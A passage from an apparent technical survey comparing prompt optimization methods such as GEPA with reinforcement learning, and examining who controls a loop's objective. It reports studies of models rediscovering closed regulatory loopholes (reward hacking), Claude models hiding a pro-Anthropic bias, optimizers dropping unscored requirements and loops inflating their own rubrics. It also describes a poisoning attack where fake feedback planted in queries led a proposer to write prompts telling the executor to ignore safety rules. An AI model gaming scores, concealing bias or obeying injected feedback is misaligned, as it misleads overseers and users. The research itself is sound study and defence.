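$$1{,}000\times\log_2(100{,}000)\approx16{,}600\ \text{bits}$$

or about 2 kilobytes. Qwen3 8B's weights take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Neither figure measures useful knowledge, but the difference explains why a prompt has to rely on what the model already knows.

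Yu and colleagues proved that a prompt much shorter than the required answer has little effect on the later parts of that answer. A prompt that is far too long can outweigh the question, so that different questions get the same answer. They recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's. But their theorems don't give the lengths at which these problems begin for a particular commercial model, and GEPA's page-long prompt for writing a one-line search query was part of a set that worked well.

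Longer prompts also need more evidence. Yu and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the share of tasks solved on a sample of *N* tasks differs from the true share by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{8L\ln(T+1)}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

whatever the prompt, provided it has at most *L* tokens from a vocabulary of *T*. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, guaranteeing a difference of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take more than nine million tasks. With 300 tasks, the bound is above 1 and so says nothing. It covers every possible string, including ones that memorize the sample, while a proposer usually writes general advice. Developers therefore have to rely on a separate test set to find out whether a prompt generalizes.

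The executor has to process the prompt again with every request. In the MATH-500 test with Qwen, GEPA's prompt increased the average input from about 163 tokens to 1,414. The answers became shorter, and the average response time fell from 143 to 99 seconds, but total tokens per problem still rose by 63%.

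## Comparison with reinforcement learning on weights

Developers who can change a model's weights can use the same tasks and metric for prompt optimization, reinforcement learning or both. In the best-known comparison, GEPA beat GRPO on average with far fewer rollouts. In later experiments that trained the weights for longer, reinforcement learning usually achieved higher final scores.

### What each rollout can teach

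If a metric only marks answers right or wrong, the score of one attempt carries at most one bit of information. For an executor that succeeds with probability *p*, the average is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when *p* is 0.01. Hard tasks also often leave GRPO with no signal, because all *G* attempts in a group score the same. The probability of that is

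$$p^{G}+(1-p)^{G}$$

With 12 attempts, a task that the model solves 1% of the time gives no signal in 89% of groups.

Text feedback can be useful even when every attempt fails. Tiwari and colleagues show this with an artificial task, finding a path between two points in a graph, which their model almost never solved at first. Reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps. When the researchers alternated it with GEPA, whose feedback showed where each path went wrong, the reward began to rise around step 50.

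The extra information comes from the feedback, so a method that changes weights could use it too. LANPO tries this by showing the model a reflection on its earlier attempts at a problem during weight training. In Tiwari and colleagues' tests on HoVer-hard, a difficult version of the HoVer fact-checking task, LANPO reached 18.0%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Whether text feedback helps therefore depends on how a method uses it.

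### GEPA against GRPO, task by task

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's lead | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | +19.00 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | +2.73 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | +13.66 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | +5.19 | 2,426 |
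| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | −6.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | +0.69 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | +5.94 | 3,936 |

GEPA outscored GRPO on five of the six tasks, but most of its average lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, the average lead is only 0.65 points. Conditions on HotpotQA and HoVer favored text feedback, because the system searches Wikipedia in several stages and GEPA's feedback lists the articles still missing, while GRPO received only the score.

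On AIME, a competition mathematics test, GRPO scored six points higher than GEPA. The test had 30 problems with five attempts at each, so the lead amounts to 9 of 150 attempts and could be due to chance. GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score on every task, including AIME, so its AIME prompt apparently did better on the 45 validation problems than on new ones.

The result is also specific to GEPA. With the same model, MIPROv2 averaged 47.84, about a point below GRPO.

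### How "35 times fewer" is counted

The paper's claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench. GEPA found its best prompt there after 678 rollouts:

$$\frac{24{,}000}{678}\approx 35$$

But GEPA searched for 3,593 rollouts in total, and nobody could know the earlier prompt was the best until the search ended. For complete runs, the ratio is 6.7 on IFBench and ranges across the six tasks from 3.4 on HoVer to 13 on the two mathematics tasks.

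The figure of 35 also compares part of GEPA's run with all of GRPO's, although GRPO may have reached its best checkpoint before the end. But the counts favor GRPO in another respect, because its 24,000 rollouts exclude the validation runs after every 20 of its 500 training steps, while GEPA's totals include validation.

### Was GRPO a weak baseline?

GRPO's one-point gain on HotpotQA is three more correct answers out of 300. The standard error of a score on that many questions is nearly three points, so GRPO may not have improved the model on this task.

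Several features of the setup may explain this. HotpotQA had only 150 training tasks, which GRPO went through about 13 times. GRPO also had to adjust all four of the system's model calls based on one final score. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts for GRPO.

The GRPO run also used LoRA instead of training all the weights. It accumulated gradients "for 20 steps before each update", so it updated the weights only 25 times in total if these were training steps, or about 1,200 times if each step was a single attempt.

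To check whether LoRA was limiting GRPO's performance, the researchers also used GRPO to train all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer with two searches and one trained model call. GEPA's lead was similar, so LoRA is unlikely to explain the HoVer result. They did not run this check on HotpotQA or the other tasks.

GRPO raised scores by 10.7 points on AIME and 5.8 on PUPA, so the setup worked at least partly. The researchers also tried several values for the learning rate and other settings by hand. GRPO seems to have made poor use of 24,000 rollouts on small training sets for multi-stage search. The experiment does not show how well it would do with more data or longer training.

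### Longer training

Tiwari and colleagues come closest to repeating GEPA's comparison with reinforcement learning. Their paper also uses Qwen3 8B, and GEPA's first author, Lakshya Agrawal, is one of its three joint first authors. The reinforcement learning method was CISPO, which scores answers relative to a group as GRPO does but limits its updates differently. The tasks were HoVer-hard and CodeIO, in which the model predicts the output of a piece of code.

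| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| GEPA only | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Alternating between the two | 43.7% | 22.9% |

Here reinforcement learning beat GEPA by 11.2 points on CodeIO and 9.6 on HoVer-hard, but it also used many more rollouts. At 256 rollouts per step, it used about 77,000 on HoVer-hard and about 282,000 on CodeIO by step 1,100, when the reported scores were measured.

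The tasks, the algorithm and the amount of training all differ from the original comparison, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of them. The reversal does show that GEPA's large lead on HoVer did not reflect a general limit on what weight training can achieve. According to the paper's abstract, adapting the context alone typically can't match the gains from updating the weights.

*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) also compares its method with GRPO. The method replaces GEPA's pool of candidates with a single prompt that a teacher model revises after reading feedback from rollouts. It matched or outperformed GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. In interactive games it was broadly competitive with GEPA, but GRPO did better on some tasks that were less suited to prompt optimization. Chang and Chen describe their results as preliminary.

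### Which behaviors each method can reach

Weight training can in principle change a model in more ways than a prompt can. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes what a method can represent from what its search is likely to find.

Suppose that for every prompt *p*, some setting of the weights would make the model behave the same way under the original prompt *p*<sub>0</sub>. Then the best weights must score at least as high as the best prompt:

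$$\max_{p}J(p,\theta_0)\;\le\;\max_{\theta}J(p_0,\theta)$$

Here *J* is the average score and θ<sub>0</sub> is the original set of weights. This does not determine which method will find a good solution first. GEPA can outperform GRPO on a limited budget because a proposer can write a useful rule directly, while GRPO has to find the corresponding weight changes through many small updates.

Wahi also points out that weight training can make an answer common that the original model would almost never produce in any practical number of attempts. This is often described as making an impossible answer possible, but that is rarely accurate, because a language model gives some probability to almost every possible text.

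*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) describes a case where prompt search found no better prompt. Before training a model to ask questions, the researchers ran GEPA on its prompt. GEPA appeared to raise the score by 87%, but on 24 new tasks the gain was 0.027 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.49). The winning prompt was longer than the original, and the original did just as well when the researchers padded it to the same length with meaningless text. A second search, with separate tasks for choosing and testing the winner, also found nothing better. The researchers concluded that any further improvement would have to come from what the model learned to ask.

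### Rediscovering closed loopholes

The strongest evidence for a difference in reach comes from a study of reward hacking, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 72 simulated sets of rules in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Of these, 32 came from real regulations with loopholes that the authorities had since closed. The researchers restored the old rules and tested whether a model trained to maximize its score would find the same loopholes.

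The model read the rules and a description of how outcomes would be scored, then wrote a strategy. It had no instructions to look for loopholes. A simulator converted the strategy into actions and calculated the outcome. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the program added a rule to close it, so the model had to look for another.

The researchers compared reinforcement learning on Qwen3-30B-A3B with three search methods that used the same number of rollouts but did not update its weights. Best-of-N samples all its strategies in one pass. IterPrompt repeatedly prompts the model for new strategies and adds each new rule to the prompt. EvoPrompt combines and varies earlier attempts. In the table, recall is the share of known loopholes that a method found, and precision is the share of its strategies that matched a known loophole.

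| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, invented rules | Recall, fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| IterPrompt | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the real rules, reinforcement learning found the most loopholes and had the highest precision. Liu and colleagues argue that Best-of-N and IterPrompt stayed close to what the original model would write, while weight updates kept moving the search to new strategies. Making the penalties in the scoring rules up to 20 times larger delayed the first discovery but barely changed how many loopholes the model eventually found.

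Reinforcement learning had no such lead on the other two sets, where the researchers had planted the loopholes. It was level with EvoPrompt on the invented rules and 8.5 points behind Best-of-N in the fictional worlds. The paper attributes this to planted loopholes being easy to exhaust, whereas models keep finding new ones in real rules. Training on the real rules did carry over to the other sets, where its best checkpoint beat models trained directly on each set by more than 15 points. Picking the best of several checkpoints makes this figure somewhat optimistic.

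A language model judged whether a strategy used a known loophole, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 93 of 100 sampled cases. The choice of search methods limits this comparison more, because none of them was GEPA and none wrote general lessons from detailed transcripts into a reusable prompt. The study is good evidence that weight updates can outperform simple search with the same number of rollouts, but it doesn't test the strongest prompt optimizers.

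### Cost

GEPA's runs on all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total, or about $14 per task. GRPO needed a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory for training and separate GPUs to generate the rollouts. The version that trained all the weights used eight GPUs. Agrawal and colleagues give no dollar figure for GRPO.

Newer prompt optimizers may widen the gap with reinforcement learning. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu et al., 2026) introduces ReAPO, which gives one agent tools for testing a prompt and reflecting on its errors. ReAPO matched or beat GEPA on six benchmarks with two to seven times fewer rollouts. A successful search can also be short. In Giummarra and colleagues' mathematics test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the winning prompt was only two revisions away from the one-line seed.

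Prompt optimization isn't necessarily a substitute for reinforcement learning. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times more executor calls, but in two of three settings no prompt fully matched its results.

The balance can change once the system is in use, because the executor has to read a long prompt with every request. Suppose an optimized prompt adds 1,250 tokens, input costs $0.10 per million tokens and weight training would cost $1,000 more than prompt optimization. The extra tokens cost $0.000125 per request, so the savings from prompt optimization last for

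$$\frac{\$1{,}000}{\$0.000125}=8\ \text{million requests}$$

This comparison leaves out any change in answer length and the cost of hosting a custom model, which can be high. Many providers also charge less for a recently processed prompt. For most small applications, the prompt will probably remain cheaper.

### Alternating between prompts and weights

Developers can combine prompt optimization with weight training. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, alternated prompt optimization with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example outputs. Their prompt optimizers did not use text feedback. Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) later optimized the prompt once and then trained the weights with GRPO.

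Tiwari and colleagues' Fast-Slow Training alternates throughout the run. In its main version, each cycle works as follows:

1. GEPA improves a set of prompts for the model's current weights, and the program keeps four to eight of them.
2. The program divides the attempts at each problem equally among these prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning scores all the attempts at a problem as one group and updates the weights, so the model learns from differences between prompts as well as between individual attempts.
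4. After six updates, GEPA starts again from the existing prompts.

On HoVer-hard, the best checkpoint from alternating between prompt optimization and weight training reached 22.9%. When the prompt was optimized first and the weights were trained afterward, the best checkpoint reached 19.3% and the run ended at 18.7%. A second prompt-first run, which gave the initial GEPA stage as many rollouts as GEPA used over the whole alternating run, ended at 18.5%, so a shortage of prompt optimization does not explain the difference. The benefit seems to come from adapting the prompts as the weights change.

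Optimizing the prompt after weight training worked better than weight training alone. In a separate test on 221 HoVer-hard problems, reinforcement learning alone scored 16.4%, adding GEPA afterward raised this to 19.3%, and alternating between the two scored 21.2%. With this many problems, a two-point difference could easily be chance. The weights from the alternating run scored 17.9% with a prompt optimized for the original model and 11.6% with the original prompt, so the trained model had come to depend on the prompt optimized alongside it.

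The relative contributions of prompt optimization and weight updates varied by task. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, and almost all of the gain came from weight updates. The researchers attribute this partly to the starting model, which was relatively poor at following instructions.

GEPA added between 18% and 48% more rollouts per training step. But alternating needed fewer steps to match the best score of reinforcement learning alone, so it used 51% fewer rollouts in total on CodeIO and HoVer-hard and 16% fewer on mathematics. The weights also stayed closer to their original values for the same score, which helped with later learning. In one run where the task changed every 200 steps, ordinary reinforcement learning gained 2.6 points after the switch to CodeIO, while alternating gained 21.3.

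### Using prompts to find answers worth learning

Prompts can also help with problems that give GRPO no signal because every attempt fails. *P2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses GEPA to find prompts for problems that the model solves at most once in six attempts. It then trains the weights on the resulting answers as if the model had received only the original question. This technique, called context distillation, means the trained model doesn't need the special prompts.

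The method has to skip tokens that are likely with the special prompt but extremely unlikely without it, because learning from them can destabilize training. In one experiment, accuracy collapsed late in training without this filter.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 hard mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% |
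| GRPO, 6 attempts per problem | 54.8% |
| GRPO, 8 attempts per problem | 54.9% |
| GRPO, 12 attempts per problem | 54.7% |
| P2O, with Kimi-K2 as proposer | 58.5% |
| P2O, with the original model as proposer | 63.0% |

P2O used six attempts per problem plus GEPA's rollouts, about as many attempts in total as GRPO with eight per problem. Doubling GRPO's attempts from six to twelve had no effect, while better prompts raised scores by as much as eight points. The gain did not depend on a stronger teacher, since the original model did better at proposing prompts than the much larger Kimi-K2.

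That last result may be partly luck. On another training set, GRPO scored 46.9%, 40.6% and 41.9% on AIME 2024 with 6, 8 and 12 attempts per problem. There is no obvious reason why more attempts would lower the score, so scores probably vary by several points between training runs. With Qwen3-8B, the two versions of P2O scored almost the same, 64.0% and 63.4%, and both beat GRPO's 59.2%.

### Training the model that writes the prompt

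Reinforcement learning can also improve the proposer while the executor stays fixed, as in StablePrompt and p1. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to write prompts for gpt-oss-20b. The proposer reads ten of the executor's attempts, each marked right or wrong, and writes one prompt. Its reward is the executor's accuracy on the same ten questions with that prompt. GRPO then makes the proposer more likely to write the kinds of prompts that scored well.

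The paper counts 12,800 rollouts per benchmark, but each of these is a written prompt that takes at least ten executor attempts to test. GEPA's rollouts are counted as executor attempts, so the comparable total is around 128,000.

The table shows accuracy on puzzles (Enigmata), varied reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) and plans for stacking blocks (PlanBench).

| Source of the prompt | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench |
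|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |

The trained model also beat GEPA and TextGrad on the first two benchmarks, even though both used GPT-5.6 Sol as the proposer and chose their best prompt on a validation set. On PlanBench, it trailed Claude Opus 5, TextGrad (51.5%) and GEPA (50.8%).

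Training a proposer this way could be worthwhile if developers reuse it. Its prompts also helped executors from other model families and one six times larger than gpt-oss-20b. But Singhal and colleagues trained a separate proposer for each benchmark. They also removed training questions on which the prompt made no difference, which cut some training sets by up to half. The method trains a model to write better prompts, so it can't help where no prompt would work.

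### When each approach wins

Prompt optimization is the better choice when the developer can't access the weights, has only a few hundred tasks or can run only a few thousand rollouts. It works best when the missing knowledge can be stated in a few instructions, such as how two searches fit together or what format an answer needs, and when the feedback explains failures. GEPA had all of these advantages on HotpotQA and HoVer.

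Reinforcement learning is more likely to outperform prompt optimization when each attempt takes few resources, training can continue for tens or hundreds of thousands of rollouts, and the model succeeds often enough for scores to differ within a group of attempts. It also suits skills that are hard to put into words, such as predicting what code will output, and, according to Wahi, behavior that must hold across many kinds of input without a special prompt.

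When the weights are available but the model rarely succeeds at first, prompts can help it produce the first correct answers for weight training to learn from. Alternating between prompt optimization and weight training is worthwhile if the developer can keep the prompt and weights together afterward, since Tiwari and colleagues' trained model lost much of its gain when they changed its prompt. If the finished model has to work without a special prompt, context distillation fits better.

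## Who sets the objective

People use the word "objective" for three parts of a prompt optimization loop: the score that decides which prompts are kept, the goal stated in the request to the proposer, and the goal stated in the finished prompt. Different people and models shape each one, and the three can conflict.

### Three meanings of "objective"

The *selection score* is the number the loop uses to keep or discard a candidate. The *stated goal* is what the developer asks the proposer to achieve. The *written goal* is what the finished prompt instructs the executor to do.

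Suppose an online shop optimizes the prompt for its customer-service assistant. Nobody can easily check whether the assistant solved each problem, so the metric counts conversations that end without a transfer to a human agent. The shop asks the proposer for instructions that help the assistant solve customers' problems. The loop then compares two prompts on 100 conversations each. Under prompt A, the assistant offers a transfer as soon as it gets stuck. Under prompt B, it must suggest three more fixes first.

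| Outcome | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant solves the problem | 65 | 60 |
| Assistant transfers the customer | 30 | 10 |
| Customer gives up | 5 | 30 |
| Selection score | 70% | 90% |

The loop keeps prompt B, although prompt A fits the stated goal better. Prompt B's written goal is to suggest three fixes, which the executor can do without knowing how the conversation is scored.

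Existing loops state the goal in different ways. OPRO's request is for an instruction that scores as high as possible. GEPA's standard request (Agrawal and colleagues) doesn't mention maximizing a score and leaves the proposer to infer the task. Biddulph and Carroll changed this request so that the proposer also checks whether the current instructions earn reward and replaces them if they don't.

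The wording of the request to the proposer can affect the result even when the metric stays the same. In one of Zhou and Cheng's comparisons on HotpotQA, the final prompt scored 43.6% when the proposer was told to keep facts about the subject. When the proposer was forbidden to include such facts, the search returned the seed prompt, which scored about 37%. Each version ran only once.

A goal can also remain in the prompt after the executor has stopped following it. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) started from prompts that required a single JSON object "and nothing else", but the metric scored only whether the answer was correct. GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad kept the key phrases of this and other unscored requirements in 61 of 63 cases. Yet on HotpotQA, 26% to 62% of responses under the optimized prompts put reasoning before the JSON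 object, compared with 2.7% under the seed prompt.

### What each party can change

| Party | What it can change | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the metric | Which errors count, and how much | Someone who reads the metric's code or measures what it leaves out |
| People who label data | Which answers count as correct | A second labeler or an expert reviewer |
| Judge's developer and rubric writer | How the judge grades open-ended answers | Someone who compares its grades with people's |
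| Writer of the text feedback | Which faults the proposer tries to fix | Someone who reads what the proposer receives |
| Proposer's developer | Which prompts the proposer tends to write or avoid | Someone who tries a different proposer |
| Person who chooses the acceptance rule | Which revisions survive | Someone who examines the rejected prompts |
| Operator | The conditions in which the prompt runs | Users, and anyone who tests the live system |

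Changing one weight in the metric can change which prompt wins. Suppose a model screens 1,000 papers for a medical review, and 50 are relevant. One prompt misses 1 relevant paper and wrongly includes 100. A second misses 10 and wrongly includes 20. If all errors count equally, the second prompt wins with 30 errors against 101. If a missed paper counts ten times as much as a wrong inclusion, the first wins with a weighted total of 110 against 120. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) describes a GEPA metric for this kind of screening that treats the two errors differently, so that the search favors prompts that miss fewer relevant papers.

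The same metric returns text containing the type of error, the paper's title and abstract, and the review's criteria. Whoever writes this text can direct the proposer toward a particular fault, but the resulting revision still has to pass the acceptance test.

Labels that seem to come from people may come partly from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a code-quality benchmark for which senior engineers scored 15 directories. The developers then tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to score the other 39 directories. A loop that optimizes against this benchmark mostly learns to agree with that model. Labels can also be wrong. In one of Wahi's loops, a corrupted label led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules.

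A judge or proposer may also have biases that its developer did not intend and its users can't see. In *Value Leakage* (2026), users asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned a possible investment. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the investment was in Anthropic, which develops Claude, than when it was in OpenAI. The models didn't acknowledge this influence in their answers or their reasoning. These questions weren't part of a prompt optimization loop, but a judge with a similar bias could favor some prompts without showing it in its explanations.

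### Acceptance rules and operating conditions

Han and Kim's experiment shows how much the last two parties in the table can change. The executor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was limited to 200 output tokens. The optimized prompts led it to reason before answering, so it often reached the limit before producing the JSON object. Han and Kim then ran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| HotpotQA result | Seed | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
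|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable answer, 200-token limit | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Correct answers, 200-token limit | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Correct answers, 1,024-token limit | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |

With the higher limit, every response contained a usable answer, and MIPROv2 went from last to first among the optimizers. An operator can therefore change which prompt is best by changing one setting. An operator whose software accepts only a bare JSON object would still have to reject many of these responses.

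The researchers also tried two stricter acceptance rules. The first accepted a prompt only if it caused no net increase in violations of any unscored requirement. On HotpotQA, this rule rejected every optimized prompt, so all nine runs returned the seed prompt and lost the whole gain in accuracy.

The second rule gave a score of zero to any answer that broke a requirement. GEPA's share of answers in strictly correct format rose from 19% to 74%, while its accuracy fell by 6 points. MIPROv2 returned the seed in all six of its runs on the two question-answering tasks. More than 90% of the seed's answers broke the format rule and so scored zero, which probably gave MIPROv2 little to build on.

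An acceptance rule can also let a model make part of the decision. In one version of Zhou and Cheng's search, a model judge read five revised prompts and chose which one to test. The average gain was about 2 points, compared with 3.6 when the search used measured scores to choose. The search returned the seed prompt on three of five datasets with the judge, compared with one when it used scores.

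In production, an operator can limit what the loop may edit. *Hierarchical Online Prompt Mutation with Dual-Loop Feedback for Guardrailed Evidence Document Generation* (2026) describes a system with a fixed table that matches each type of failure to one category of instructions. The system edits only those instructions and checks the new version against format and policy rules before using it. Whoever writes the table thus decides which parts of the prompt the system can change in response to each type of failure.

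### Is the metric's author in control?

The usual view is that whoever writes the metric controls the result. The argument has four premises:

1. The loop returns the candidate with the highest score.
2. Nothing in the loop can change the metric.
3. The proposer writes at least one prompt that produces the behavior the metric rewards most.
4. The scores and feedback that the loop receives are genuine.

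If all four hold, whoever writes the metric determines what kind of behavior the loop selects, even without writing any of the prompt. The loop uses the metric to rank candidates, and the proposer largely determines which candidates are available.

The first premise does not hold when no score is used to select the prompt. For example, Singh and colleagues' coding agent had open-ended instructions that left it to decide which changes counted as better. In GEPA, the proposer also has to infer the task, but a wrong inference usually has to pass two rounds of scoring before it can affect the result.

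Biddulph and Carroll's results are a problem for the third premise, because their proposers seemed to avoid suggesting reward hacking until the researchers explicitly asked for it. A metric can only select from prompts that have been written, so the training a developer gives the proposer can keep some high-scoring behavior out of the optimization loop. The metric's author might not notice, because the score would just stop rising. This isn't a dependable safeguard, since a developer can change the request or use another proposer.

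Developers can enforce the second premise by preventing the optimization loop from changing its own metric. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), a coding agent improves prompts for safety filters under a written specification that lists the objective, the data, the constraints and what the agent may change. The agent can't modify the code that calculates the metric.

Wahi's system divides the work further. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change, and a third, called the Teacher, grades the draft. None of them can apply a change. A fourth component, the Orchestrator, has that power, but it applies a change *p* to the current prompt *S* only if

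$$M(p)\wedge T(p)=1$$

Here *M* is 1 if the change passes the mechanical checks, and *T* is 1 if the Teacher approves it. The Orchestrator then keeps the change only if the pass rate on the training tasks does not fall. The Teacher can't overrule a mechanical rejection.

The Teacher still has some influence that the metric's author did not choose. When the Teacher rejects a draft, the drafting model reads its objections and can try again, up to three times. Wahi warns that the drafts may come to satisfy the Teacher without improving performance on the task.

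### Loops that revise their own judge

Some loops revise the rubric as they run, by design, because a fixed rubric can stop being useful. For example, if a medical rubric covers accuracy and clarity but not warnings about unsafe treatments, two answers may get the same score even though only one includes the warning.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DecoEvo*, optimized two texts together: a prompt *s* for answering questions and a prompt *g* for writing a rubric for each question. The average score on a set of questions *D* is

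$$J(s,g)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q\in D}S\big(q,\,r_q(s),\,R_q(g)\big)$$

where *r<sub>q</sub>* is the answer to question *q*, *R<sub>q</sub>* is its rubric and *S* is the judge's score. *J* can rise because the answers improve or because the rubrics become easier, and the number alone doesn't show which.

The experiment compared three ways to treat the rubric-writing prompt. The first kept it fixed, and the second accepted changes according to the score *J*. The third, DecoEvo, ignored *J* and used two audits. One audit checked whether the rubrics covered what each question required. The other used pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. A model had chosen the better answer in each pair without seeing the rubric, and the audit checked whether the new rubrics gave that answer a clearly higher score. DecoEvo accepted a change if it improved the result of at least one audit and did not make the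 other noticeably worse.

The table shows average scores on five benchmarks in medicine, writing and research questions, graded with rubrics that the loops never saw.

| Model | No optimization | Fixed rubric prompt | Changes accepted by score | Changes accepted by audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 61.7 | 60.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 65.0 |

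The second and third methods differed only in how they accepted rubric changes, yet one did worse than a fixed rubric prompt and the other did better. When changes were selected by score, GPT-4o still scored 89.1 out of 100 on a set of medical questions under the loop's own rubrics at the end, although its score under the official rubric had peaked and then declined. A developer without an outside rubric would not have seen the decline.

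Revising the judge moves control to whoever writes the rule for accepting revisions. In DecoEvo, Chen and colleagues also wrote the audit instructions for each type of task. They used the same model to answer questions, write rubrics, grade and audit, so the model has influence too. If the model consistently overlooks some quality, the audits may also miss it.

*PReMISE* (2026) restricts its revision step to a fixed list of operations so that the step cannot silently broaden a rubric. Wahi rewrote a judge's instructions over six rounds to make its scores match reference scores, but the improvement leveled off. Only a constraint on the order of the judge's output helped reliably.

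### Poisoned feedback

The fourth premise fails if an outsider can tamper with what the loop learns from. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can insert or alter some of the user queries used for optimization but can't reach the model's weights, its training or the optimizer's code. In some experiments, the attacker also controls the score, as could happen if someone compromised an outside scoring service. Companies may be exposed to query tampering if they optimize prompts on customer queries that their staff can't read for privacy reasons.

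The researchers ran TextGrad for 50 steps, with GPT-4.1 as both executor and proposer and "You are a helpful assistant" as the seed prompt. In most experiments, all the training queries were harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. After each step, the researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of 300 other harmful requests that produced a harmful answer. Their main result is the highest rate in the run minus the seed's rate:

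$$\Delta\text{ASR}=\max_t \text{ASR}_t-\text{ASR}_0$$

| Experiment | Highest ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries, helpfulness score | 5% | −2 |
| Harmful queries, correctness score | 27% | +18 |
| Harmfulness used as the score | 54% | +48 |
| Harmfulness used as the score, with GPT-5.1 | 24% | +24 |
| Fake feedback inside the queries | 30% | +23 |
| Fake feedback, correctness score | 56% | +48 |
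| Fake feedback, only 10% of queries from HarmBench | 18% | +10 |
| Fake feedback, with the defense | 15% | +7 |

Harmful queries alone did not make the model less safe when the loop used the helpfulness score. After the first batch, the proposer rewrote the prompt to tell the model to refuse such queries, and every later prompt in that run was safer than the seed.

The largest increases came from manipulated feedback. The researchers secretly replaced the helpfulness score with a measure of harmfulness but still asked the proposer for a more helpful prompt. The proposer followed the score and wrote prompts that told the executor to ignore its safety rules. The result was similar with Trace, where the rate rose by 45 points. A proposer's safety training can therefore fail to protect a loop when the score rewards harmful output.

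An attacker can mislead the proposer without access to the real score. In the fake-feedback experiments, the queries contained text that imitated the loop's feedback, and the proposer seems to have treated it as genuine. The average helpfulness score was 0.57 with the attack and 0.61 without it, so someone watching only that number could easily miss the problem.

The comparison between queries and feedback also depends on the metric. With a correctness score, harmful queries alone raised the rate by 18 points, almost as much as fake feedback did with the helpfulness score. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness score partly measures safety too, which would explain why it protected the model. In that case, a developer could remove the protection just by choosing a different metric.

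The proposed defense marks the start and end of every query so the proposer can distinguish a user's text from real feedback. It cut the increase from 23 points to 7 and returned the average helpfulness score to 0.61. The researchers also suggest comparing several independent metrics and investigating large disagreements, but did not test this. Each experiment ran only once, and reporting the worst of 50 steps makes small increases hard to interpret.

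### Control in reinforcement learning

In GRPO, the reward goes directly into the formula that updates the weights. No proposer interprets it, so the proposer's developer and the writer of the text feedback have no role. The metric's author, the labelers and the judge still shape the objective, as do the people who configure the training, for example by choosing how strongly to penalize the model for drifting from its original behavior.

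The trained model's existing habits still matter, because GRPO can reinforce only behavior that appears in the model's attempts. But training includes so many attempts that rare behavior often appears. A strategy that occurs once in 10,000 independent attempts has about a 91% chance of appearing at least once in 24,000. If it scores well, the update makes it more likely in later attempts. Training can therefore make a model use a strategy it initially tends to avoid, whereas a proposer's weights, and the dispositions stored in them, stay the same throughout a prompt loop.

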